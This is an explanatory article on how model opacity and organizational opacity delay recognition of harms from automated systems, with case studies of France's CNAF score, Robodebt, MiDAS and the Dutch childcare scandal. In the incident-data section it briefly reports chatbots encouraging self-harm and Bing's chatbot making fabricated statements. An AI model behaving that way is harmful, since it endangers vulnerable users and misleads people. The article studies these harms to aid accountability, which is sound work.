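# Model Opacity and Organizational Opacity: Why Harms from AI Systems Are Recognized Late

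## What are model opacity and organizational opacity?

In AI, opacity means that people cannot find out how a system reaches its outputs, or how those outputs affect the people they concern. Model opacity means that people with full access to a model and its records still cannot say why it produces its outputs. Organizational opacity means that evidence of a harm exists, or someone could have collected it, but it never reaches the people who could recognize the harm. Either one can let a harmful system run for years, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other. The harms discussed here do not involve deliberate deception by a model.

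France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, gives every household on its books a risk score and uses the scores to choose whose files to investigate for overpayment. The newsroom behind Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* took apart the version in use from 2014 to 2020, together with the newspaper Le Monde. It has 33 variables, such as income, disability benefits and the ages of the children. Each possible answer carries a fixed number of points between −0.81 and +0.89. A computer adds up the points and puts the total through a standard curve:

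risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of about 0.41 gives 0.6, roughly the score at which a household becomes likely to face an investigation. Anyone with the list of points and a calculator could work out a family's score, but the CNAF did not release the list for more than a decade.

BERT, a neural network for processing text that Google released in 2018, is the opposite case. Anyone can download it, including the millions of learned numbers that determine its outputs, and smaller companies adapt it for their own products. But nobody can go through those numbers, as one can the French list of points, and say why the network puts a given sentence in one category and not another.

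### Forms of opacity and types of black box

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code even when it is public. The third comes from how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates. *What's happening inside the black box?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016), a blog post on Burrell's paper, explains that a learning system may process billions of examples with thousands of properties each, and that it revises its own rules as it trains, so its final logic need not resemble any reasoning a person would follow. The post adds that large teams often patch programs together from older code, which makes the programs hard for even experts to understand.

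Secrecy falls under organizational opacity, and the opacity of machine learning is model opacity. Technical illiteracy is harder to classify, but it seems best to count it as organizational because the obstacle disappears once someone with the right training gets access. Most people on benefits would have understood little of the French source code, but data journalists could read it.

People confuse these forms of opacity, and the confusion can be convenient. *CAF*, by the French digital rights association La Quadrature du Net, quotes a former director at the CAF, France's family benefit offices, who argued that the algorithm was neutral because "no one can explain why a file is targeted". Staff and claimants may well have been unable to explain it, but the model itself was not opaque, since anyone who had the list of points could have explained any file in a few minutes.

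Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses a simpler division. A black box is either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that is proprietary, and some models are both. Her main example of a model that is proprietary without being complicated is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. Experts designed it from surveys, without machine learning. It takes in more than 130 factors, but its documentation indicates to Rudin that people could interpret it if its owner published it. (This is an inference from outside, as it has to be while the formula stays secret.)

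She compares COMPAS with a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida data. The whole model has only three conditions. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three prior offenses. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rule list and COMPAS had similar error rates.

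Crossing the two types gives four combinations:

| | Simple enough for a person to follow | Too complicated for a person to follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | The CORELS rule list | BERT |
| **Secret** | COMPAS | Google's search ranking |

Google's ranking system is in the last cell because the company keeps it secret and because a modern search engine is a very large collection of code and learned components. Google hides the system from competitors and, as Philosophical Disquisitions notes, from people who would game it.

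Secrecy can leave an investigator worse off than complexity. Rudin observes that when a complicated model is open, an investigator at least knows which variables go in and what form the model has. When a simple model is secret, the investigator may not even be able to submit a test case. Secrecy and complexity also reinforce each other. Outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a short formula, so an owner who wants to keep a formula secret has a reason to make it longer. Rudin also believes that an equally accurate readable model usually exists, which would make much of the complexity a choice.

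An organization can make a scoring system less opaque without changing the type of model it uses. In January 2026 the CNAF published the source code of a new scoring model online, including the weight of every variable. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the agency kept logistic regression, the same additive method as before, because people can read it. The main change was that outsiders could now inspect the model, though the choice of variables also changed.

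### The four parts of organizational opacity

The table covers only the model. Even when anyone can inspect the model, a harm can stay hidden if the evidence of what happened to people is held elsewhere or doesn't exist. Proprietary secrecy is therefore only one part of organizational opacity, along with lack of access to data, fragmented responsibility and missing logs.

Under proprietary secrecy, the organization withholds information about the system from outsiders, often including the rule itself. Companies usually cite trade secrets, while public bodies more often argue that people would game the rule. For example, La Quadrature du Net's lawyer Bastien Le Querrec recounts in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF* that the CNAF refused to give the association its code, arguing that publication would compromise the fight against fraud. In December 2022,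 France's commission on access to administrative documents partly agreed, saying the agency could withhold the current version but had to hand over old ones.

Rudin doubts the gaming argument in general. She argues that a score that people can game probably measures the wrong thing. One of the French variables gives her some support. Lighthouse Reports found that a household's score went down if it had emailed the agency within the past two months and up if the last email was three to four months old. A claimant who knew this could have lowered the score by emailing more often, which has nothing to do with whether the benefits were correct. The 2026 model leaves out data on such contacts.

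Missing data access means that outsiders cannot get a system's inputs, outputs and outcome data, which record what happened to people after the system acted on them. Outsiders can still lack this data after secrecy ends. The journalists had working code and could score any imaginary family, but the agency gave them only totals, so they could not learn which real families had been flagged and then cleared. Of the households flagged since 2019, 35 percent had to repay something, compared with about 15 percent of households checked at random in 2016 and 2017. So the score found overpayments, probably at about twice the rate of random checks, although the years do not match. The journalists could not tell from the totals whether disabled people or single parents faced a disproportionate share of investigations that found nothing.

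Totals can also be presented in very different ways. By CNAF's count, the model selects fewer than 1 percent of all checks, but the great majority of the 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic. Lighthouse Reports counted the intensive investigations, in which inspectors may arrive unannounced, question neighbors and go through bank records, and found that a high score had prompted nearly seven in ten of them.

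The 2026 code release left part of this gap open. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports that the agency did not publish the data from which the model learned its weights. La Quadrature du Net objects that without this data nobody can check whether the model reproduces social biases. The training data would help to show where the weights came from, but one would still need outcomes for each group to find out who bears the errors.

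When responsibility is fragmented, each party has information that the others lack. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool from a vendor that built it on another company's pre-trained network. The hospital sees what happens to its patients, the vendor hears complaints from many hospitals, and the network's maker knows what went into the training data. Even if none of them is hiding anything, no one has all of this information or is responsible for gathering it.

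This is close to what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996 as the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) sets out the four levels at which she found it. Companies produce software without any one person answering for all the decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, and some modules are borrowed. Programs depend on other programs. Hardware adds faults that can be hard to tell from faults in the code. Machine learning involves even more people, since one group frames the task, others choose and train the model, and others monitor it in use. Nissenbaum was concerned with blame, while recognizing harm depends on evidence, but the same divisions spread both across many people. Making the model readable does not solve this, because even a perfectly legible formula doesn't show who chose the data or who received the complaints.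 *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, however, treats tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can solve.

Missing logs are the one part of organizational opacity that leaves insiders without the evidence too. If an agency recalculated its scores every month and kept only the latest, neither a family visited in March nor a judge could find out in September what score had prompted the visit. Disclosure would not help, because the agency would no longer have the score. Having records but never examining them is a different problem. The CNAF's director confirmed to Le Monde in 2023 that the agency had never audited any of its models for bias, although it had data on more than 700,000 investigations.

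### From harm to recognition

A harm usually comes to light in steps. After it occurs, people notice a pattern, attribute the pattern to the system, and explain how the system causes it. Then the organization acknowledges the harm. Not every case goes through all of these steps, and they can overlap.

In the French case, the scoring began in 2010. By 2016, a study by the sociologist Vincent Dubois with the CNAF had shown which groups the checks fell on. Le Querrec recalls that around 2022, groups of benefit users were telling his association about an algorithm that always seemed to pick the same people, in particular those on minimum income support. The association then confirmed from academic work and the agency's own website that an algorithm selected files for checks, so it had good grounds for attribution before it had seen any code. The explanation came in 2023, when the association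 ran simulations with the old code and saw the score rise as signs of hardship accumulated. It published in November, and Le Monde and Lighthouse Reports followed in December.

Acknowledgment has been slower. The agency told the journalists that it chose its variables "without discriminatory intent". In a statement on the site of the union federation Solidaires, the claimants say that an internal CNAF study from 2025 recognized the discriminatory effects. If so, the agency knew internally what it had not admitted publicly. France's rights ombudsman found that a presumption of indirect discrimination seemed established, according to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that 25 organizations were asking the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court,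 in January 2026 to ban the algorithm.

Public recognition means that someone has publicly attributed the harm to the system using evidence that others can check. It doesn't require an explanation or an admission. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air quality readings from the company BreezoMeter. Rudin recounts that the readings indicated that the air was ideal for outdoor activities, while other models indicated that it was dangerous and people found ash on their cars. Nobody outside the company could say what had gone wrong inside the model, and Rudin expects that nobody ever will. But people could still say that the readings were wrong, because they could compare them with the other models and the ash.

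Comparing a system's outputs can show that it treats groups differently, but not how it does so. When the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was racially biased, it fitted its own model to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that a formula using only age and criminal history could produce much the same scores, since both correlate with race.

Model opacity most directly makes harms hard to explain, while organizational opacity can stop people from noticing a pattern of harm at all. Model opacity can also keep people from noticing harm when outputs look right and only examining the model's workings would raise suspicion. To tell which kind caused a delay, one can ask whether people would have recognized the harm sooner if that kind had been absent and the other had remained.

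Some delays come from neither kind of opacity. They come from causal uncertainty, where the link between system and harm stays unsettled even though both the model and the records are open. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* gives the hypothetical example of a skin cancer classifier with an expected accuracy of 94 percent. Among 1,000 patients, its developers would expect about 60 wrong results. Seventy could easily be bad luck, since the count ordinarily varies by seven or eight in either direction. A hundred would be very hard to attribute to chance, but finding such a pattern takes many patients and reliable follow-up. If the system missed a single patient's cancer, complete records would prove the error but would not settle whether a more careful design would have avoided it.

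The French score raises a similar difficulty. According to La Quadrature du Net, an anti-fraud manager at the CAF had written years before the algorithm existed that the risk came from benefits tied to precarious lives. Inspectors who believed this might have investigated many of the same people without any score. Publishing the formula cannot show how many; that would require knowing how staff chose files before 2010, or having some offices work without the score for a while and comparing their choices with those of offices that use it.

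## How can a delay be traced to one kind of opacity?

Nobody has directly measured how long the public takes to recognize harms from AI systems. The closest figure comes from three public databases that collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from the press: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the OECD. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged records of the same event, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. A language model used each record and the articles it cited to label the kind of harm, the people harmed, the organizations that provided or used the system and, where possible, the date the harm began. A smaller model relabeled a tenth of the incidents. A person also labeled 100 incidents and agreed closely with the main model (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement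 expected by chance).

The records included a start date for 4,276 incidents, a little under half. For incidents with both dates, the database's date was a median of 117 days after the harm began. About a quarter of the lags were 5 days or less, and about a quarter were 485 days or more.

The median is only a rough guide to public recognition because the databases date incidents differently. The OECD's monitor uses the day a news report came out. The other two use the date their editors gave for the incident itself, and where the editors gave only a month or year, the researchers usually used the date of the earliest news report from that period. None of these dates requires evidence that others can check, because the databases include allegations. The researchers also counted later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident, so if a newspaper reported a complaint in 2022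 and an auditor confirmed it in 2025, the incident would probably carry the 2022 date.

The start dates are imprecise too. When an article said only that a harm began in 2021, the researchers used January 1, 2021, which can add up to a year to the lag. Other articles showed only that the harm was already under way by some date, which makes the lag look too short. Individual cases can also be far from the median. The French benefits score, for example, has a lag of about 13 years.

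### What companies disclose

Allmendinger and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether companies warn investors about such harms. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements. These filings are one way internal knowledge becomes public. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and for 1,901 incidents they could compare a company's filings from before and after.

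In half of these incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. In December 2018, for example, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to the hospital. Amazon's annual filings before and after the accident did not mention any harm from AI. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or under 2 percent.

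The press covered that accident, however, so the harm was public even though the company had not disclosed it. Every other incident in the study also had to become public before a database could list it. The disclosure figures therefore show how little outsiders would have learned from company filings alone, not how long it took to recognize the harms.

Counting half of the incidents as disclosed is generous because the researchers matched incidents to filings by type of risk, so a very general warning could be enough. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as prior disclosure of its Bing chatbot's fabricated statements in long conversations. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

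Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as crashes and false outputs, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. The researchers attribute this gap to companies disclosing what could cost them money, since harms spread across the public rarely give anyone grounds to sue. But the researchers could not observe these costs, so some companies may have faced a material risk and not disclosed it.

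The share of incidents whose risk type a company never disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Companies don't seem to have started disclosing these risks because of their own incidents. The researchers counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk, and only 6 percent came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Most companies started at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT.

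Companies had disclosed the risk in advance for 58 percent of the incidents in which they only supplied the system, compared with 24 percent of those in which they only deployed it. Fragmented responsibility may partly explain the gap, because a deployer often knows little about how its supplier's system can fail.

None of this shows which kind of opacity delayed recognition. The study's coding scheme has a single label for harms that arose because people could not explain or audit a system's decisions. Model opacity can prevent people from explaining a decision, while organizational opacity is usually what prevents them from auditing it.

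### Failures that raise no alert

An organization has to notice a failure in its system before it can tell the public. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) examined 36 public incidents and classed 19 (53 percent) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert went off and the failure was found through an audit, a manual review or a user complaint.

Bajaj separates two reasons for such silence. Blindness is incidental when a known monitor, such as a filter that searches a chatbot's outputs for personal data, would have caught the failure but nobody had installed it. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. The blindness there also seems incidental, since the airline could have checked such answers against its own policy. Blindness is structural when no check on any of the system's signals could show whether it was working or failing.

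The main example of structural blindness is an error in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. One line of code calculated a correction wrongly, while all the usual measurements of training looked normal. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification. But Bajaj also lists a direct audit of the miscalculated quantity as a way to detect the error. If that audit counts as an available check, the error is a case of a missing monitor instead.

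Incidental blindness is a form of organizational opacity, since someone could have collected the evidence but nobody did. Structural blindness is distinct from model opacity, although the two look similar. The error in TRL was in code that anyone could read. If a neural network's error rate suddenly doubled, an alert could go off at once even though nobody could explain why.

The 53 percent figure is weak evidence. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second person labeled 20 incidents and agreed on the type of failure in every one, but did not check whether it had raised an alert. Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of evaluation, which Bajaj counts as silent by definition. Without them, the count is 14 of 31, or 45 percent. Bajaj advertises 50 real-world incidents, but 14 are composites and are left out of the 53 percent. The other 36 come from court documents, regulators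 and the press. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 37 to 68 percent. Some of the cases are also not AI in the usual sense. For example, Horizon, the accounting system behind the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 British sub-postmasters, was conventional software.

### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test, which means imagining a case without one kind of opacity at a time, has five steps:

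1. Date the first harm and its public recognition. The time between them is the recognition lag.
2. Find out which evidence led to recognition, who had it earlier, and when someone could first have collected it.
3. Imagine that people with access could have read the model, but leave the secrecy, the split records and the missing logs in place. Estimate when recognition would have come.
4. Imagine instead that the evidence had reached people who could use it, but leave the model unreadable. Estimate the date again.
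5. Imagine both changes together and estimate the date a third time.

In an invented case, a city's housing office begins using a vendor's neural network on March 1, 2021, to rank applications for emergency housing. From the first week, the network ranks people too low if an interpreter filled in their form. The office keeps the rankings, the city's shelters keep lists of who sleeps there, and neither sees the other's records. On March 1, 2025, after a recognition lag of 48 months, researchers who have finally obtained both sets of records publish a comparison. It shows that applicants who used an interpreter ended up in shelters far more often than other applicants with similar needs.

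If the vendor's engineers had been able to read the network, they would have noticed the problem at their first annual review, in March 2022. But their contract forbids them to publish anything about the model, so the public would still have waited until March 2025. If instead the network had stayed unreadable but the office and the shelters had pooled their records and published the results, a year of cases would have been enough to show the pattern. People would have recognized the harm in March 2022 without knowing why the network behaved as it did. Making both changes would not have made the date any earlier.

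Organizational opacity therefore accounts for 36 of the 48 months and model opacity for none. The other 12 months would have passed anyway because the evidence took that long to build up.

The answer depends on the details of the case. Suppose the records were public from the start and the engineers were free to speak, but only 30 of 20,000 applicants a year used an interpreter. The forms show who filled them in, along with hundreds of other details, and nobody thinks to compare applicants on that one until March 2025. An engineer who could read the network would have known in March 2022 which applicants to look at. Since there was no organizational opacity, model opacity alone caused the delay.

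The test is easiest to misread when either kind of opacity alone would have caused the whole delay. Suppose that few applicants used an interpreter, that the records were separate, and that the contract kept the engineers from speaking until a leak in March 2025. Pooling the records would not have helped, because nobody would have known which applicants to compare, and neither would a readable network, because the engineers could not have told anyone. Step 5 shows that the two kinds of opacity together delayed recognition by 36 months, but someone who stopped after step 4 would conclude that neither mattered.

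The two kinds of opacity can also combine to cause a delay that neither would cause alone. Suppose many applicants had used an interpreter and the engineers had been free to speak, but the records were separate. Outsiders couldn't have found the pattern because they lacked the records, and the engineers couldn't have found it because they couldn't read the network. Removing either obstacle would have saved 36 months. Adding the two savings gives 72 months, which is longer than the whole lag, so the blame can't be divided between them. The city could have saved the 36 months with whichever remedy was cheaper.

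| Recognition lag in months | Nothing changed | Readable model | Open records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational opacity caused the delay | 48 | 48 | 12 | 12 |
| Model opacity caused the delay | 48 | 12 | 48 | 12 |
| Either would have caused it alone | 48 | 48 | 48 | 12 |
| The two reinforced each other | 48 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Real cases will be less tidy, and everything outside the first column is an estimate. The estimates are most convincing when events removed one kind of opacity and left the other unchanged. In the French case, La Quadrature du Net showed how the score worked within about a year of the ruling that entitled it to old versions of the code. Nobody had made the formula easier to read in the meantime, so secrecy must have delayed the explanation.

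### Why the known cases lean toward organizational causes

The test needs a date of recognition, so it works only on harms that surfaced. It therefore probably undercounts delays caused by model opacity more than those caused by organizational opacity. When a company conceals evidence, someone inside knows about it and can leak it, or a court can order its release. If a harmful pattern exists only in a network's learned numbers, there may be no one who knows about it and no document that records it.

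Incident databases are also biased. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that records based on news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow, diffuse harms. Slow harms are also likely to take the longest to recognize.

Many of the best-documented cases involved models too simple to show model opacity, such as the French score and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts by averaging people's incomes. In such cases step 3 changes nothing, because the model was readable all along. If nine out of ten famous cases turned out to have organizational causes, but eight of the ten used simple formulas, only the other two would provide evidence about how often model opacity delays recognition.

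Official inquiries also tend to favor organizational explanations. They usually exist to establish who knew what, when they knew it and who should have acted, so they collect emails, contracts and testimony. These sources are good for finding ignored warnings, which are evidence of organizational opacity. But an inquiry that has found an ignored warning has little reason to ask whether a readable model would have exposed the harm even earlier, and its members may not have the skills to find out.

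### Correcting for late and missing reports

Public-health agencies also have to work with reports that come late or never. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, apply a method called nowcasting to AI incidents. It uses past delays to estimate how many recent cases are still unreported:

estimated incidents = incidents reported so far / share normally reported by this point

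The researchers' delay curve for self-driving cars implies that about 60 percent of incidents normally reach the database within a month. At that rate, if six incidents from a given month are in the database a month later, the estimated total for that month is 6 / 0.6 = 10.

Late reporting distorts lags as well as counts. Records ending in September 2026 could include a harm that began in January 2025 only if its lag was under about 20 months. Recent harms with longer lags are still missing, which biases the 117-day median downward. An analyst could reduce this bias by using only harms that began many years ago, but would learn less about current systems.

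Nowcasting assumes that the reports will eventually arrive. Abraham and colleagues could check this for self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. From 2019 to early 2025, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the AI Incident Database never had more than four incidents in a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months raised it to 0.20 at most, which could still be chance. Delay therefore does not explain the gap. The comparison is imperfect because the database also covers incidents outside California, but most collisions appear never to have reached this press-based record.

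Missing reports need a different correction. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count mixes three things, which one can write as a product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

With a complete register such as California's, the researchers can estimate the last term. Without one, they treat the database count as a minimum, and they give no estimate if the plausible range for the true number spans more than a factor of 100. They also prefer to compare two periods, because the share recorded cancels out if it stays the same. If a database captures 5 percent of harms in both years and its count rises from 10 to 20, the real number has doubled from 200 to 400. But the count would also double if journalists covered twice the share of harms while the number of harms stayed the same.

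A single disclosure can have the same effect. Mengesha and colleagues counted 2 conversations in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The 2025 figure came from 12 database entries, six of which described individual people. Nearly all of the increase must therefore come from a few broader entries, one of which draws on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Much of the jump probably reflects what the company chose to publish, though the harm may well have grown too.

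These methods help least with the harms that stay hidden longest. Abraham and colleagues discarded delays of more than five years and impossible negative delays, which together typically made up 8 to 13 percent of records. This is reasonable for estimating how many incidents happened last month, but it would have excluded a case like the French score.

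## Why did automated benefit systems harm people for years?

Incident counts cannot explain why a particular harm stayed hidden, so we need to look at individual cases. Benefit systems are a good place to start because governments, courts and journalists have examined several of them closely. They also range from simple arithmetic to machine learning, so we can see whether harms took longer to recognize when the models were harder to understand.

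### Australia's Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to find people who had supposedly under-reported their wages while on benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services took a person's annual wage figure from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to explain. It demanded repayment from anyone who failed to show that the original report was right.

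Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13. While on benefits she correctly reports no income. Her wages for the year are A$26,000, so averaging gives:

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

She now appears to have A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a simplified rule), the scheme would treat each of her 13 payments as A$500 too high and demand A$6,500 that she does not owe.

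Income averaging is accurate only for people whose pay hardly changes, and few people on benefits have such steady pay. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* describes an analysis of government data by Professor Whiteford, who found that almost nobody who earned money had completely stable earnings.

*Accountability and justice*, which called for a royal commission into the scheme, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. Some people went without food and some took their own lives, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Officials had projected that the scheme would save about A$1 billion, but the article puts the cost to the government at more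 than A$2.4 billion.

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014, the Department of Social Services obtained advice that using averages to calculate entitlements might be unlawful. The March 2015 proposal to a cabinet committee mentioned neither the averaging nor the advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. By the time of the cabinet meeting, several of those officials knew that it would, and their department had accepted, or at least stopped contesting, Human Services' view that averaging was lawful as long as people could dispute a debt first.

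By the end of 2016, critics were publicly calling the averaging inaccurate and possibly unlawful. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, opened an inquiry. When the Ombudsman asked for legal advice on averaging, Social Services at first left out the 2014 advice. After a second request, it sent that advice along with newer advice from 2017. A Royal Commission later found that the 2017 advice was incorrect and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. The explanation sent with the advice implied that Human Services had changed the process to address the earlier concerns, but the final scheme was essentially the same as the 2014 plan. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the senior official who approved the reply had meant to mislead. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the scheme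 was consistent with the law, and Human Services resumed it.

The Ombudsman's own lawyers were not fooled by this deception, so it does not fully explain the Ombudsman's mistake. In an appendix to their draft report from March 2017, they described the averaging precisely and concluded that no statute authorized it. Someone cut the appendix before publication, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no explanation for the cut.

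Other evidence was scattered across individual appeals. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions many decisions by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal that rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. A person who won could escape a debt, but other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of hearing about the decision. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions where people can easily find them, and that Social Services report the significant ones to its head.

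The formula was readable all along, so only organizational opacity could have caused a delay, and the length of the delay depends on whether we mean recognizing that the scheme was inaccurate or that it was unlawful. The inaccuracy became public about a year and a half after the scheme started. The unlawfulness did not become clear until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the averaging broke the law. If the Ombudsman had published the missing appendix in April 2017, the public would have had an official finding to that effect 29 months earlier. If ministers had seen competent independent legal advice in 2015, the harm might not have happened at all. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks they would very likely have refused to approve the scheme without a change in the law.

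The missing evidence also seems to have affected what victims received. The government settled a class action in 2021 and paid out about A$112 million the following year. SBS notes that this settlement did not take into account what the Royal Commission later uncovered. The victims' lawyers appealed it in 2024, and on June 23, 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people have registered, so an equal split would give each A$3,800. The lawyers expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start on individually assessed claims in mid-2028.

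### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraudulent benefit claims. MiDAS went further than Robodebt by accusing people of fraud, not just overpayment. It also searched six years of old claims, so someone could be accused in 2013 over a claim from 2007. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024), the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines had been added automatically. The claimants complained that the agency had seized paychecks, tax refunds and other assets without due process (Michigan Attorney General, 2022).

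Accounts of the state's own error figures differ. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, and that an initial state review found an error rate of 93 percent. If that rate applied to all of them, at least 46,500 would have been wrong. But InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the 93 percent referred to findings that no human had reviewed, and that the state had by then confirmed just over 20,000 false findings out of about 50,000. The two figures are consistent if roughly 21,500 findings were fully automatic, since 93 percent of 21,500 is about 20,000.

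The University of Michigan (2024) later estimated that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. If that is right, many of the findings that a human handled must have been wrong too.

The agency could have discovered this almost immediately by checking 20 of the fully automatic findings at random, since about 18 or 19 of them would have been false. Appeals also provided evidence. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found in February 2016 that the fraud finding had been upheld in only 8 percent of appeals. People who appeal are not a random sample, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but a rate that low should have prompted someone to check the other findings.

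Fewer people appealed than should have. In April 2016, the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. It was hard to tell from the agency's records which people were guilty and had no defense, and which were innocent but never learned of the accusation.

Claimants sued in 2015 in Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency. A separate federal lawsuit, which the United Auto Workers union helped bring, ended in a settlement in early 2017. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in Bauserman that the claimants could receive money for the violation of their rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. Not everyone who had been wrongly accused was eligible (Michigan Public, 2022). A judge gave the agreement final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after the system went into use.

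The litigation took much longer than recognition, however. The recognition lag was 28 months, counting from October 2013 to the auditor's figures in February 2016. A readable model would probably not have shortened it much, because even someone who knew why the computer had picked a claimant had to check the claimant's file to find out that the accusation was false. A public review of a few dozen findings in January 2014 would have exposed the problem about two years earlier, even if MiDAS had been completely unreadable.

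### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can apply to Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, for money toward the cost of formal childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the country's data protection authority investigated. Over several years, Toeslagen wrongly stopped or reclaimed the benefits of tens of thousands of parents. The algorithm was only one part of what people often call an algorithm scandal.

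Toeslagen used a risk-classification model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. According to a government letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, employees, not the model, always decided whether someone was entitled to benefits. Once an application was selected, a team could ask the parents for documents and compare them with the legal conditions. Until the end of 2019, Toeslagen applied those conditions strictly. If certain information was missing, an employee could stop the benefit and claim back what the family had already received.

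The model affected which families Toeslagen scrutinized, and strict enforcement determined what happened to them next. If Toeslagen had picked the same number of files at random, just as many families would have faced the same strict enforcement, though foreign parents would probably have made up a smaller share of them. If it had kept the model but asked parents for the missing papers before demanding repayment, the model would still have been unfair but would have ruined far fewer people.

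The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority, fined the finance minister €2.75 million. It found that Toeslagen had used applicants' nationality for an indicator in the model from at least March 2016 to October 2018, and had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities without a legal basis until June 2020. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) adds that the office should have deleted those records in 2014 but still had more than 1.4 million in May 2018. These findings show that the model used nationality unlawfully, but not how many families it singled out because of it.

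Outsiders noticed parts of the pattern early. Nextens reports that a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was keeping parents' second nationalities in an Excel file. A nursery in Almere raised the alarm after half of its parents lost their benefits, nearly all of them of foreign origin. The agency had seen the spreadsheet and the nursery knew which of its parents had lost money, but neither could see how Toeslagen selected parents, including the model it used.

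The evidence was also split up inside the government. The treatment teams handled one family at a time, and the nationality indicator was in a model that ran before a file reached them. According to another letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the government waited until the end of 2019 to ask its central audit service to map how the tax authority built its risk models and selection rules. Toeslagen had just stopped using the model because it needed the staff to handle a growing number of objections and complaints, not because of discrimination. According to a later letter from the Tweede Kamer, management formally shut the model down in July 2020 because it did not meet data protection rules, and approved the assessment of its privacy risks eight months later, in March 2021.

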